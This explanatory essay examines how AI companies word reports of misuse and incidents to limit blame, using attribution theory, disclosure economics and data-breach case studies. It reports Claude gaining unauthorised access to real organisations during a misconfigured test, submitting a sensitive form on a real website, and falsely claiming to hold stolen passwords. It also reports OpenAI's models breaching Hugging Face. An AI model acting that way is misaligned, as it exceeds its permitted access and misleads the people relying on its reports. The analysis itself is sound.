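# Blame avoidance in AI companies' reports of misuse and incidents

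## What AI companies report, and what only they can see

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large AI models, which customers use through a chat window or connect to their own software. Some customers use the models for fraud, spying or breaking into other people's computers. Occasionally a company's own systems cause damage, or an intruder gets into the company itself. Most of what the public knows about such events comes from the companies, which publish accounts of the abuse they find and, less regularly, of their own failures.

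A company that reports misuse of its AI or an incident involving it has a stake in how the report reads. If the attacker was exceptionally skilled or worked for a government, or if a failure had an unlikely combination of causes, readers will be slower to ask why the company did not prevent it. Blame avoidance is acting or speaking to reduce the blame one receives, whether or not one is at fault. A report can serve that purpose and still be accurate. For example, a company that names a foreign intelligence service as the culprit may benefit from doing so and also be right.

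### Three kinds of event

Misuse is when a person or group breaks a company's rules by using its AI model to do harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an ordinary example, in which a network very likely based in Cambodia advertised a sham dating service to Indonesian men on social media. The network passed those who replied to a chatbot posing as a receptionist, and staff using ChatGPT then pressed the men to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers used the model for roughly the same tasks as honest customers do. Questions about the company's own part concern its safeguards: the model's training to refuse certain requests, the automated filters that flag suspicious ones, and the investigators who close accounts.

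In October 2026, outside researchers' AI agents broke into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the researchers, from a firm called Cathedral, reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages. Anthropic said they did not reach customers' conversations, its source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

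A company's own models can also cause harm without a hostile outsider. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a search through 141,006 test runs of its model, Claude. In the tests, Claude was told to break into made-up companies inside an environment that was meant to be sealed, but a misconfiguration had left it open to the internet, and in three incidents Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) later reported milder cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

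An incident is an event in which an AI system, or a failure at the company running it, caused harm or broke a limit set for it. The term covers break-ins and the acts of a company's own models, while a customer's crime committed with a working model is misuse. Some events are hard to classify. Criminals steal API keys, the secret strings that identify a customer's software to the provider, and run attacks through the victims' accounts. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic stressed that the thieves had taken the keys from its customers and had not compromised its own systems. By that account, the thefts were not break-ins at Anthropic. The same event can also be a different kind of incident for each company involved. When OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026, Hugging Face suffered a break-in and OpenAI had a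 problem with its own models.

### How the events come to light

The public learns about misuse mainly through threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they say they found and stopped. OpenAI has published threat reports since 2024, and Anthropic issued three in 2025 and another in September 2026. A typical report covers a set of cases, each with a code name or number for the culprits, a description of what they did with the model, and a statement that the company closed their accounts.

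Research posts are a looser form, in which a company's scientists write up their studies. Anthropic used one to analyse 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It has also used research posts to report its own models' misbehaviour, separately from the documents it publishes with each new model.

Companies notify victims privately, and sometimes the notice is how a victim first learns of the incident. Anthropic wrote to the three organisations that Claude had entered, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. Hugging Face, itself a victim, promised in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) to contact any customers or partners whose data the intruder had accessed.

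The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, distinguishes two forms of reporting to public authorities in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority, usually required by law, after an event that meets defined criteria. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which a company may choose to brief officials. The forum argued that many near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, should be shared voluntarily. It also warned that companies will share less if they expect penalties for what they disclose. The warning may well be sound, but the forum's members have an interest in which events must be reported, because they would have to file the reports. In either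 form, the information goes to officials or other companies, and the public learns of it only if someone publishes it.

Outsiders can also learn about incidents without the company's consent. Cathedral's researchers knew firsthand what they had reached at Anthropic. Hugging Face announced its intrusion on July 16, 2026 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Journalists also report what sources tell them, though companies may dispute it. Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI had taken several days to connect its agent to the attack. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

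### What a provider sees

A company that runs a model on its own computers holds an unusually intimate record of its customers. It has their account details, billing details if they pay, the network addresses they connect from, the text and files they send (prompts) and the model's replies (outputs). OpenAI could read the daily reports that the Cambodian scammers had ChatGPT write, which gave each victim a "kill" value, the sum the scammers hoped to extract at the end. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

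A company uses such traces to make an attribution, a judgment about who was behind an attack, usually given with a level of confidence. In another case, OpenAI found accounts drafting emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified Chinese characters usual on the mainland, not the traditional ones usual in Hong Kong. They worked mostly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. OpenAI concluded that the accounts likely originated in China. A careful operator could fake any of these signs, and none of them shows who the users worked for. The wording of an attribution therefore matters, because "likely originated in China" is only about location, whereas Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) uses the phrase "state-sponsored", which is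 a claim about who gave the orders.

Providers also create gaps in the record. Some business customers insist on zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and outputs. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. If the monitor misses something, investigators presumably have no stored conversation to review.

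### What it does not see

Most of a crime committed with an AI model happens outside the provider's view. A provider sees a scammer draft a message but not the victim's bank transfer, and it sees a hacker ask for code but often not what the code did on the target's machines. OpenAI wrote that it could not independently verify that scammers were taking in thousands of dollars a day, as their own messages suggested. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 espionage report that it could see only the use of Claude. Claude had sometimes told the attackers that it held working passwords when it did not, so a transcript in which a model reports a successful theft does not prove that the theft took place.

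Attackers also spread their work over several companies' products. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that this leaves investigators with "just a glimpse" of how attackers use any one model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). What a company finds out can also depend on luck. In a later OpenAI case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model only because the user returned and had ChatGPT edit status reports on it.

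When a provider closes an account, it may lose sight of an operation that continues elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on other models on local machines, and Anthropic's ban did not affect it. Stolen API keys also make misuse harder to trace, because the attacker's requests appear under the name of the key's owner.

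Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the use of Gemini, Google's model, and on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates security breaches at victim organisations. Google can therefore sometimes see an attack from the victim's side, which most AI developers cannot do.

When a company's own model does the damage in a test, the company instead has the full transcript, including the model's written reasoning, and the victim may know nothing about the incident.

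### Why outsiders can rarely check the account

To check a company's account of an incident, an outsider needs either the company's records or the victim's. Companies seldom release their records, which contain customers' private data and sometimes instructions for causing harm, and they often don't name the victims. In October 2026 Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations whose websites Claude had misused, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail about each case for the same reason. These are good reasons, but they leave readers unable to check the company's account with the victims.

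An indicator of compromise is a technical trace, such as an internet address or the digital fingerprint of a file, that lets others check whether the same attacker reached them. Any organisation can search its own logs for a published address, and a match would give it evidence that did not come from the AI company. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes indicators for several cases, but its 2025 espionage report includes none. Critics of the espionage report had to work largely from Anthropic's own text. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, for instance, took two facts from Anthropic, that the model had falsely claimed successes and that few of the intrusions had worked, and suggested that the first might explain the second.

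Independent evidence sometimes exists. The FBI and a law firm that scammers had impersonated issued public warnings about one of the frauds OpenAI described. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 attack events itself, and The Record noted that Hugging Face's account of how the intruder got in differed materially from OpenAI's. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack and kept records, OpenAI's account would have been the only one.

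So the company that reports an incident is usually also the main witness to it, and its own precautions are in question. At Anthropic, for example, the Threat Intelligence team investigates misuse and writes up the cases. It belongs to the Safeguards organisation, which is responsible for the protections that the attackers got past. This makes sense for repairing those protections quickly, but it also means that the people who describe a lapse work alongside the people who may have to answer for it.

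A company's conflict of interest does not show that its account is false. Anthropic published its July 2026 findings even though the two victims it reached had noticed nothing. A company trying only to avoid blame would be unlikely to do that. However, Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face intrusion, when other developers could expect similar questions.

### Four choices

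When a company learns of an event, it decides whether and when to report it, how to classify it, and whom or what to name as its cause. Blame avoidance can influence each of these decisions, and so can ordinary caution.

Companies choose which known cases to publish. Anthropic wrote that its September 2026 report covered the "most notable and novel" cases it had identified, not typical misuse. Readers cannot work out from such a selection how common state-backed attackers are among all abusers, because they don't know the total from which the company drew its cases. The 832 banned accounts provide only a partial total, because they include only accounts that Anthropic caught.

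Readers can more easily see how long a company took to disclose an incident when it gives dates. The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's tests happened in April 2026. The company began its review on July 23, had found all three by the next day, wrote to the victims on July 27 and published on July 30. It took longer with its espionage report, which it published in November 2025, about two months after detecting the campaign. A company may delay because it is reluctant to disclose or because it is still finding out what happened. The Frontier Model Forum argued that deadlines that assume a finished analysis will produce "premature and unreliable reports".

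How a company classifies an incident affects which questions people ask next. In July, Anthropic judged its test incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools, and an alignment failure means the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. The July judgment implied that the remedy was mostly better-sealed test environments. In a September follow-up, Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. By then, its researchers had altered one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, and the model had still taken offensive action.

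In a misuse case, the company usually names the attacker as the cause. It then chooses how much to say about the attacker's skill and backing, and how much about the safeguard that let the attack through. When there is no attacker, the company has more causes to choose from. In its July post, Anthropic named a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the test environment, the resulting misconfiguration, a prompt that set no limits on where Claude could search, and the lack of real-time monitoring. It then said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The causes it named differ in preventability, meaning whether reasonable precautions by the company would have stopped the event. Anthropic conceded that checking the internet connections before the tests began would have helped expose the problem sooner.

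## How blame is assigned, and why the attacker's skill matters

Anthropic conceded that an earlier check would have helped expose its misconfiguration. This matters because people blame a company mostly for what it could have prevented. *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, by the political scientists Hood, Jennings and Copeland, defines blame as two perceptions, that avoidable harm occurred and that a particular person or organisation was responsible for it. Anyone who wants to reduce blame can try to change either perception.

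A claim that the attacker was highly skilled can make the harm seem less avoidable and the AI company less responsible. A skilled attacker might have done the same damage without the company's model, in which case the model added little avoidable harm. The same attacker might also have got past any reasonable safeguard, in which case the company seems hardly responsible. If the attacker was a beginner who relied on the model to write the code, the company looks worse on both counts.

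### Control over the cause

Psychologists call the study of such judgments attribution theory. In its standard version, *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (Weiner, 1985) sorts the causes people give for events by three properties: locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person), stability (whether it lasts) and controllability (whether someone could have chosen otherwise). Lack of aptitude and laziness are both internal causes of failing an exam, but people think only the lazy student could have done something about it.

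Controllability matters most for blame. People tend to feel anger when they think another person could have controlled the cause of a harm, and pity when they think the person in difficulty could not have helped it. Weiner cites a survey by the psychologist James Averill, who asked people to describe occasions that had made them angry. In 59% of the episodes they blamed an act they thought voluntary and unjustified, and in another 28% an accident that someone might have avoided, for instance by taking more care. Most people know this and choose their excuses accordingly. Someone who misses a social engagement is more likely to mention a flat tyre than a decision to stay in and watch television, and children as young as five understand the tactic.

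A company that wants to avoid blame should therefore name a cause that is outside itself and beyond its control, and a foreign intelligence service is ideal. A flaw in a supplier's software is less useful, because readers may ask why the company relied on that supplier. The company should also describe its own lapse as temporary and already repaired, because people expect a lasting cause to produce the same result again, and a lasting fault makes them angrier than a momentary one.

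Reisenzein (2014) judged that probably no other theory of its kind had been tested so extensively. However, most of Weiner's own evidence concerned achievement, such as how people explain exam results, and Weiner cautioned that the links between causes and emotions are common but not invariable. A break-in also has at least two causes, an attacker the company does not control and a weakness it does. Attribution theory describes how people react to each cause but not which one they will think about, and the company's report can influence that by how much space it gives to each.

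### Victim, accident or preventable

The communication scholar Timothy Coombs applied attribution theory to organisations in his situational crisis communication theory. He and his colleagues ran experiments on how people judge organisations in different kinds of crisis, and grouped the crises into three types by how much responsibility people assign to the organisation. The last column of the table below applies the theory to AI companies.

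| Crisis type | Examples in the theory | Responsibility people assign | What a company would tend to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Natural disaster, product tampering, false rumour | Very weak | Hostile outsiders targeted us |
| Accident | Equipment or product failure from a technical fault | Small | A technical fault had effects nobody intended |
| Preventable | Accident from human error, deliberate misconduct | Very strong | An apology, compensation and a list of repairs |

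This scheme classes technical error as an accident and human error as preventable, though the same event can often be described as either. "A misconfiguration left the test environment open" and "our engineers left the test environment open" could both describe one mistake. The theory predicts that readers will judge the second more harshly, which gives companies a reason to prefer the first.

A data breach could fit any of the three types. A break-in resembles product tampering, a software fault resembles an equipment failure, and a neglected security update is human error. Calling the attacker exceptionally skilled makes the event look more like the victim type, in which the company is held least responsible. This is harder in a case of misuse, because the victims are the people the attacker robbed or spied on, and the company supplied one of the tools. The company can still present itself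 as having been deceived.

An organisation's past also affects how much a crisis damages its reputation. If it has had similar crises or treated people badly before, a victim crisis does as much damage as an accident normally would, and an accident does as much as a preventable crisis. A company with a record of lapses therefore has a reason to call the latest event unprecedented, so that it does not seem part of a pattern.

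The theory recommends a full apology for only some crises. In the experiments, a full apology after an accident protected an organisation's reputation no better than an excuse accompanied by information and concern for those affected. A full apology also costs more, and an excessive response can make people suspect that the event was worse than they had thought. Coombs puts the safety of the people affected ahead of reputation, and says that managers who offer an excuse need solid evidence for it. Journalists can reject the excuse and describe the crisis in their own way, but they have less to work from when an AI company holds nearly all the evidence.

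### What politicians do

The idea of blame avoidance comes from the study of government. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. Weaver attributed this to voters' negativity bias, their tendency to respond more strongly to real or potential losses than to gains. Brookings' *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013) connects this with loss aversion, the finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that a loss affects people more than an equal gain.

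Weaver expected politicians to keep awkward matters off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass the buck, and abandon an unpopular position for a popular one. An AI company could similarly leave a case unpublished, dwell on the attacker, or blame a contractor. It could also join the call for the whole industry to do better, which spreads the responsibility.

Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) divides blame avoidance into three strategies. Presentational strategies use argument, excuses and the handling of news to influence what people think. They include winning the argument, drawing a line under the matter, changing the subject and keeping a low profile. Agency strategies arrange who is formally responsible, usually by delegating. Policy strategies replace judgment with fixed procedures, so an official can say the rules left no choice.

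AI companies can deflect blame through delegation, fixed procedures and presentation. A company that hires an outside firm to build its tests has delegated part of the work, and its terms of use make customers responsible for what they do with the model. A published safety framework allows it to say afterwards that it followed its procedures. Companies may have good reasons for each arrangement that are unrelated to avoiding blame. But Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007) point out in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* that delegation and fixed procedures deflect blame only if they are in place before the trouble starts. After that, officials have to rely largely on presentation. A company's incident report will therefore mostly show presentational strategies, while evidence of delegation and fixed procedures is in the contracts and policies it wrote earlier.

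The same study tested whether officials retreat in stages, first denying that there is a problem, then admitting the problem but not responsibility for it, and admitting both only when no other position is tenable. It followed about 100 days of newspaper coverage of two British scandals over the grading of school-leaving exams, in Scotland in 2000 and in England in 2002. Ministers took two to three weeks to admit both the problem and their responsibility, but neither case opened with a plain denial, so the pattern fitted only loosely.

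Hood, Jennings and Copeland later examined 106 responses to personal scandals by four heads of government, including Bill Clinton and Tony Blair. They again found a partial tendency to retreat in stages. They also found that a leader's response had a systematic effect on the next day's blame in the press only when it was a personal statement. Most of the leaders' attempts to avoid blame therefore seem to have achieved little from one day to the next.

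In survey experiments on how executives respond to crises, Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, found that taking responsibility may serve a leader better than deflecting it. This makes blame avoidance harder to detect, because a company that admits fault may be being candid, trying to limit the damage, or both.

### Where companies differ from politicians

The ministers in the exam scandals were answering complaints that students, parents and newspapers had already made. An AI company is often the first to speak about an incident, and sometimes nobody else knows it happened. The company's first defence is then to say nothing, and it may never need another. Researchers who look only at published statements will miss the cases in which silence worked.

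Credit also matters more to a company than it does to Weaver's politicians. A company that publishes a threat report shows customers that it watches for abuse and everyone that its models are powerful enough to interest spies. If avoiding blame were its only aim, it would leave most misuse unreported. The theory explains how a company words a report better than it explains why the company publishes one.

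A politician mostly has to worry about voters, while an AI company answers to customers, investors, regulators and sometimes courts, and the same statement can help with one and hurt with another. A claim that foreign spies used its model may reassure a business customer who wonders whether the company is careless, but alarm an official who is deciding whether to restrict such models. The theory that a company will choose the wording that attracts the least blame is therefore incomplete unless we know whose blame it fears most.

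### What the attacker's skill tells an audience

The attacker's skill is evidence about a company's defences as well as an excuse for their failure. Customers can rarely inspect those defences, so they have to draw conclusions from successful attacks. How much they should conclude from an attack depends on how skilled the attacker was.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that 30% of companies have weak defences and the rest have strong ones. An unskilled attacker succeeds against weak defences 50% of the time and against strong ones 5% of the time. A skilled attacker succeeds 90% and 60% of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a breached company had weak defences. After a breach by an unskilled attacker it is

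(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.150 / 0.185, or about 81%.

After a breach by a skilled attacker it is

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.270 / 0.690, or about 39%.

The gap arises because an unskilled attacker is ten times as likely to beat weak defences as strong ones, while a skilled attacker is only one and a half times as likely. Skilled attackers beat most companies, so their success is only weak evidence about any one company's defences. It still raises the audience's estimate of the chance that the defences are weak from 30% to 39%, so a company that truthfully reports a highly skilled attacker looks slightly worse than if no one had broken in.

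It may help to count companies. Imagine 2,000 of them, each attacked once, half by skilled attackers and half by unskilled ones.

| | Weak defences | Strong defences | Total | Share with weak defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims of unskilled attackers | 150 | 35 | 185 | 81% |
| Victims of skilled attackers | 270 | 420 | 690 | 39% |
| All victims | 420 | 455 | 875 | 48% |

These figures assume that attackers pick their targets without regard to the defences. If they looked for weak companies, a larger share of their victims would be weak.

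In the example, skill means the skill used in the attack. Government hackers can also guess a password, and if that is how they got in, the 81% figure is closer to the truth than the 39% figure. A claim that the attacker worked for a state therefore excuses the company less than a claim that the attack took skill, though the two often appear together.

### If every victim claims a skilled attacker

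Suppose the audience cannot check what a company says about its attacker. If one of the 185 victims of unskilled attackers admits that its attacker was unskilled, the audience will put the chance that it had weak defences at 81%. If it claims a skilled attacker instead, the audience will take it for one of the companies to which it gives a 39% chance. A company that cares only about blame will therefore claim a skilled attacker.

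An attentive audience will eventually notice that all 875 victims claim a skilled attacker. The claim then carries no information, so the audience falls back on the average for all victims, 48%. But its estimate for a company that admits to an unskilled attacker still rises to 81%. Because admitting this makes a company look worse than the others, the habit can persist even when nobody believes the claim.

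When every breached company makes the same claim, those with strong defences lose on average and those with weak defences gain. The audience then puts the chance of weak defences at 48% for both groups. With honest reports, it would on average put the chance at about 42% for companies with strong defences and about 54% for those with weak ones. The exceptions are 270 companies with weak defences that were breached by skilled attackers and would have gained from honest reporting, and 35 with strong defences that were breached by unskilled attackers and would have lost from it.

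The damage is smaller when only some companies exaggerate. If half of the victims of unskilled attackers told the truth, the audience could put those companies at 81% and all the companies that claimed a skilled attacker at about 44%. The honest companies would be worse off for telling the truth, and the exaggerators would gain at the expense of companies that really had faced a skilled attacker.

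The example shows what a reasonable audience should conclude. Real audiences may reason differently, and experiments on what people believe after a data breach address that separate question. The example also shows why a claim about the attacker can be worthless as evidence even when most of the companies making it are telling the truth, since 690 of the 875 claims here (79%) are true.

### Evidence that others can check

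The claim regains its value if only companies that are telling the truth can back it up. Suppose victims of skilled attackers can sometimes produce evidence that outsiders can check, and victims of unskilled attackers never can. A company with such evidence will show it, and the audience will put it at 39%. The remaining companies will have a worse average, and how much worse depends on how often the evidence exists.

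| Share of skilled attackers' victims who can prove it | Chance of weak defences, with proof | Chance of weak defences, without proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | no such cases | 48% |
| Half | 39% | 54% |
| Nine in ten | 39% | 70% |
| All | 39% | 81% |

So the same unsupported claim deserves more suspicion in a field where companies usually offer proof than in one where they rarely do. In the table, careful and careless companies are assumed to be equally able to produce proof. If careful companies keep better records, which seems likely, proof would help a company more than the table shows, and a lack of proof would hurt it more.

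An indicator of compromise can support a claim about who the intruder was, but it does not by itself show that the intruder did anything difficult. Signs that the intruder used a previously unknown software flaw, confirmed by the software's maker, would be more direct evidence of skill.

The audience judges a company's defences by the attacker's skill because it cannot see the defences themselves. An outside auditor who examined them before or after the breach could provide better evidence by reporting on them directly. In the example, a company that proved its defences were strong would not need to mention the attacker. A report that describes the attacker at length but gives little detail about the safeguard that failed is less useful, though the company may have had security reasons for writing it that way.

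### When silence counts against a company

In economics, the argument that sellers will reveal even bad news goes back to *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981). In both models, sellers can withhold information but cannot lie, because whatever they disclose can be checked. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product.

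Suppose sellers have goods with quality scores from 1 to 10, all equally common, and each has a certificate to prove the score. If nobody showed a certificate, buyers would assume the average, 5.5, so sellers with scores of 6 or more would gain by showing theirs. The average among the rest would then fall to 3, so sellers with scores of 4 and 5 would show theirs too, and so on down. In the end only sellers with the lowest score have nothing to gain by showing a certificate, and buyers can assume that anyone who doesn't show one has a score of 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

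The last row of the table above shows the same result. When every victim of a skilled attacker can prove it, a company that offers no proof reveals that its attacker was unskilled. The other rows show what happens when one of the conditions fails. If some victims of skilled attackers cannot prove it, a company's failure to offer proof is weaker evidence that its attacker was unskilled. AI companies often cannot prove it, because they see only part of an operation and attackers can disguise where they come from.

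Unravelling also requires that companies can release proof with little harm to themselves or others. An AI company's records may contain private data, dangerous instructions, or details that would help the culprits avoid detection next time. Even a company whose records would reflect well on it might reasonably withhold such material. The more reason a candid company would have to withhold something, the less its absence should count against a company.

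The most demanding condition is that the audience must know there is something to disclose. In the example of the 2,000 companies, if outsiders learn of a breach only when the victim announces it, and no company does, the audience has no reason to move from its starting estimate of 30% for each company. The estimate for a company that came forward with perfect proof of a skilled attacker would rise to 39%. Even its best possible disclosure would make it look worse than saying nothing, so a company that cares only about blame will keep quiet.

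Unravelling cannot begin here because the companies with the best news cannot prove it. In the market for goods, the seller with a score of 10 starts the process by showing a certificate. The equivalent here is a company that was never breached, and it is very hard to prove that nothing happened. Such companies stay silent because they have nothing to report, so the audience cannot distinguish them from companies that are hiding a breach. Honest reporting by other victims makes silence less suspicious. If every other victim came forward, the audience would see only a 16% chance that a silent company had been breached.

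If a company has not said whether an incident happened, its silence is only weak evidence against it, even if many companies are hiding something. Once an incident is public, withholding details is stronger evidence, provided the company probably has them and could release them safely. Leaving out a victim's name means little, because victims often ask not to be named. It means more if the company leaves out the kind of technical evidence it has published in similar cases, and more still if it refuses to show that evidence in confidence to a trustworthy outsider.

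## Claims of a sophisticated or state-backed attacker after data breaches

Companies that lost customers' data were describing their attackers long before AI companies began to do so. After some of those breaches, a regulator or the police worked out what had happened, so readers can compare their findings with the company's first statement. Some of these statements contain a sophistication claim, which says that the attacker or method was unusually skilled, advanced or unprecedented. Others attribute the attack to a state.

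### UnitedHealth and the suspected nation state

Change Healthcare, which belongs to the American health insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between pharmacies, doctors and insurers. On February 21, 2024, hackers locked its systems. UnitedHealth reported the attack the next day to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies listed on US stock markets, and attributed it to "a suspected nation-state associated cyber security threat actor". Board Cybersecurity's *2024-02-22 UNITEDHEALTH GROUP INC Cybersecurity Incident* (2024) reproduces the filing. The company did not name a government or offer evidence, according to SC Media's *Change Healthcare attack linked to state-backed threat actors*. SEC rules required UnitedHealth to describe the nature, scope and timing of the attack but not to identify the attacker, so the attribution was voluntary.

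On March 8 UnitedHealth amended the filing to refer to "cybercrime threat actors". The company presented this as an update and did not mention that it had dropped its suspicion that a state was involved. It also called the attack "unprecedented".

UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, gave a fuller account to the Senate Finance Committee on May 1. *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024) identified the attackers as ALPHV, also called BlackCat, a ransomware group that encrypts victims' files and demands payment to restore them. On February 12 the group used stolen login details to enter a remote access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The attackers then moved through the network "in more sophisticated ways", copied data, and launched the ransomware nine days after they first got in. UnitedHealth already required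 multi-factor authentication throughout the company, and Change Healthcare had been recommending it to others, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024).

Witty was candid about the portal and apologised. The claim of sophistication remained, but it now applied to what the criminals did after they got in. That may be accurate, but it matters less to whether the breach was preventable, because a second login step might have kept them out.

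The first filing could have been an honest mistake, since investigators had had one day and the company corrected itself 15 days after filing. But the Senate HELP Committee (2024), which oversees health policy, still quoted the original wording in mid-May, after the correction, in a letter asking UnitedHealth to account for its protection of patients' data.

### TalkTalk and the teenagers

On October 22, 2015, the British phone and internet provider TalkTalk (2015) announced a "significant and sustained cyberattack" on its website. In a letter to customers, it added that cyber criminals were "becoming increasingly sophisticated". TalkTalk did not write that the criminals who attacked it were sophisticated, but many customers would have read the letter that way.

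The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated the TalkTalk breach for a year. ICO's *TalkTalk cyber attack* describes the method as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands through a web page and the database runs them. The regulator called this a common attack that had been understood for more than ten years. TalkTalk had acquired the vulnerable pages in 2009 when it bought another company's UK business, and its database software had a bug whose fix had been available for more than three and a half years. The site had been attacked in the same way in July and September 2015, but TalkTalk did nothing because it was not monitoring the pages. The October attack exposed the personal data of 156,959 customers, and TalkTalk was fined £400,000, the regulator's largest fine up to then.

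The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, concluded that TalkTalk's failings had let hackers in "with ease", the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. A 17-year-old admitted hacking the website and posting details of the weakness where others could see them (Pinsent Masons, 2016). A court later jailed two more men, aged 23 and 21, for 12 and eight months respectively (Pinsent Masons, *Men behind TalkTalk data breach jailed*).

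"Sustained" was a fair word for the attack, which lasted from October 15 to October 21. TalkTalk was also unusually quick to disclose it. The House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Cyber Security* (2016) praised the company's board for going public within a day, when it would take two weeks to find out how many customers were affected. It also said that a company running an online shop could no longer plead ignorance of SQL injection. TalkTalk was open about what customers might have lost, but the impression it gave of the attackers made the company look better than it deserved.

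### Optus and the minister

In September 2022, the Australian telecoms company Optus disclosed a breach that exposed information about 9.8 million people. Its chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, apologised and said it should not have happened. She also called it "a sophisticated attack" and declined to give details, saying the police were investigating, according to *How Optus was hacked* (Bonyhady, 2022).

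Three days later the cybersecurity minister, Clare O'Neil, contradicted her. In the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Interview with Rafael Epstein on ABC Melbourne* (2022), O'Neil said the hack was "not particularly technologically challenging" and blamed Optus. Asked on television that evening whether she accepted that the attack was sophisticated, she replied "Well it wasn't. So, no", according to Junkee's *The Minister For Cyber Security Has Absolutely Ripped Into Optus* (2022). A person claiming responsibility had told a journalist that they got in through an interface that required no login, according to The Record's *Australian cybersecurity minister lambasts Optus for ‘unprecedented' hack* (2022).

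O'Neil had a political stake in the dispute. An opposition politician had just accused her of neglecting the breach, and in the radio interview she argued that the previous government had left telecoms companies out of a law that would have let her set their security standards. She also called the attack unprecedented in Australia's history. She was describing its scale, while Optus was describing its method, but a reader who saw only the adjectives could easily think they agreed.

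The Australian Communications and Media Authority, the telecoms regulator, later sued Optus. According to iTnews' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error*, the regulator alleges that the interface did have an access control, but that Optus weakened it by mistake in a code change. Optus noticed the error on its main website in August 2021, about three years after making it, but did not fix it on the subdomain that the attacker later used. The regulator described the attack as "a simple process of trial and error", according to TechRepublic's *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures*.

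*Optus Disputes Severity Of Cyberattack* (ChannelNews) reported that Optus confirmed the coding error but disputed the regulator's assessment of the attack. Optus said that a "motivated and determined criminal" had imitated ordinary customer activity and switched among tens of thousands of internet addresses to avoid detection. If so, the attacker made some effort to stay hidden, but could still have found the way in by trial and error. No court has yet ruled on how hard the attack was. The privacy regulator brought its own case in 2025. *Optus class action, regulatory cases over Australian data breach* (Sinha, 2025) reported that a judge has set the first stage of a customers' class action for June 2027, and that the regulators' cases are also due that year.

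### JPMorgan, Yahoo and the Russian state

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, did not itself blame a state for the theft of its customers' data in 2014. That August, the press reported that the FBI was looking into a possible Russian government role, in retaliation for sanctions (e.g. Los Angeles Times, *Hackers hit JPMorgan; FBI probing possible Russian government role*, 2014). DW's *Cyberattacks on US banks* (2014) reported that security experts had told Bloomberg the attack seemed "far beyond the capability of ordinary criminal hackers". The bank's spokeswoman said only that companies of its size faced attacks nearly every day and that it had several layers of defence.

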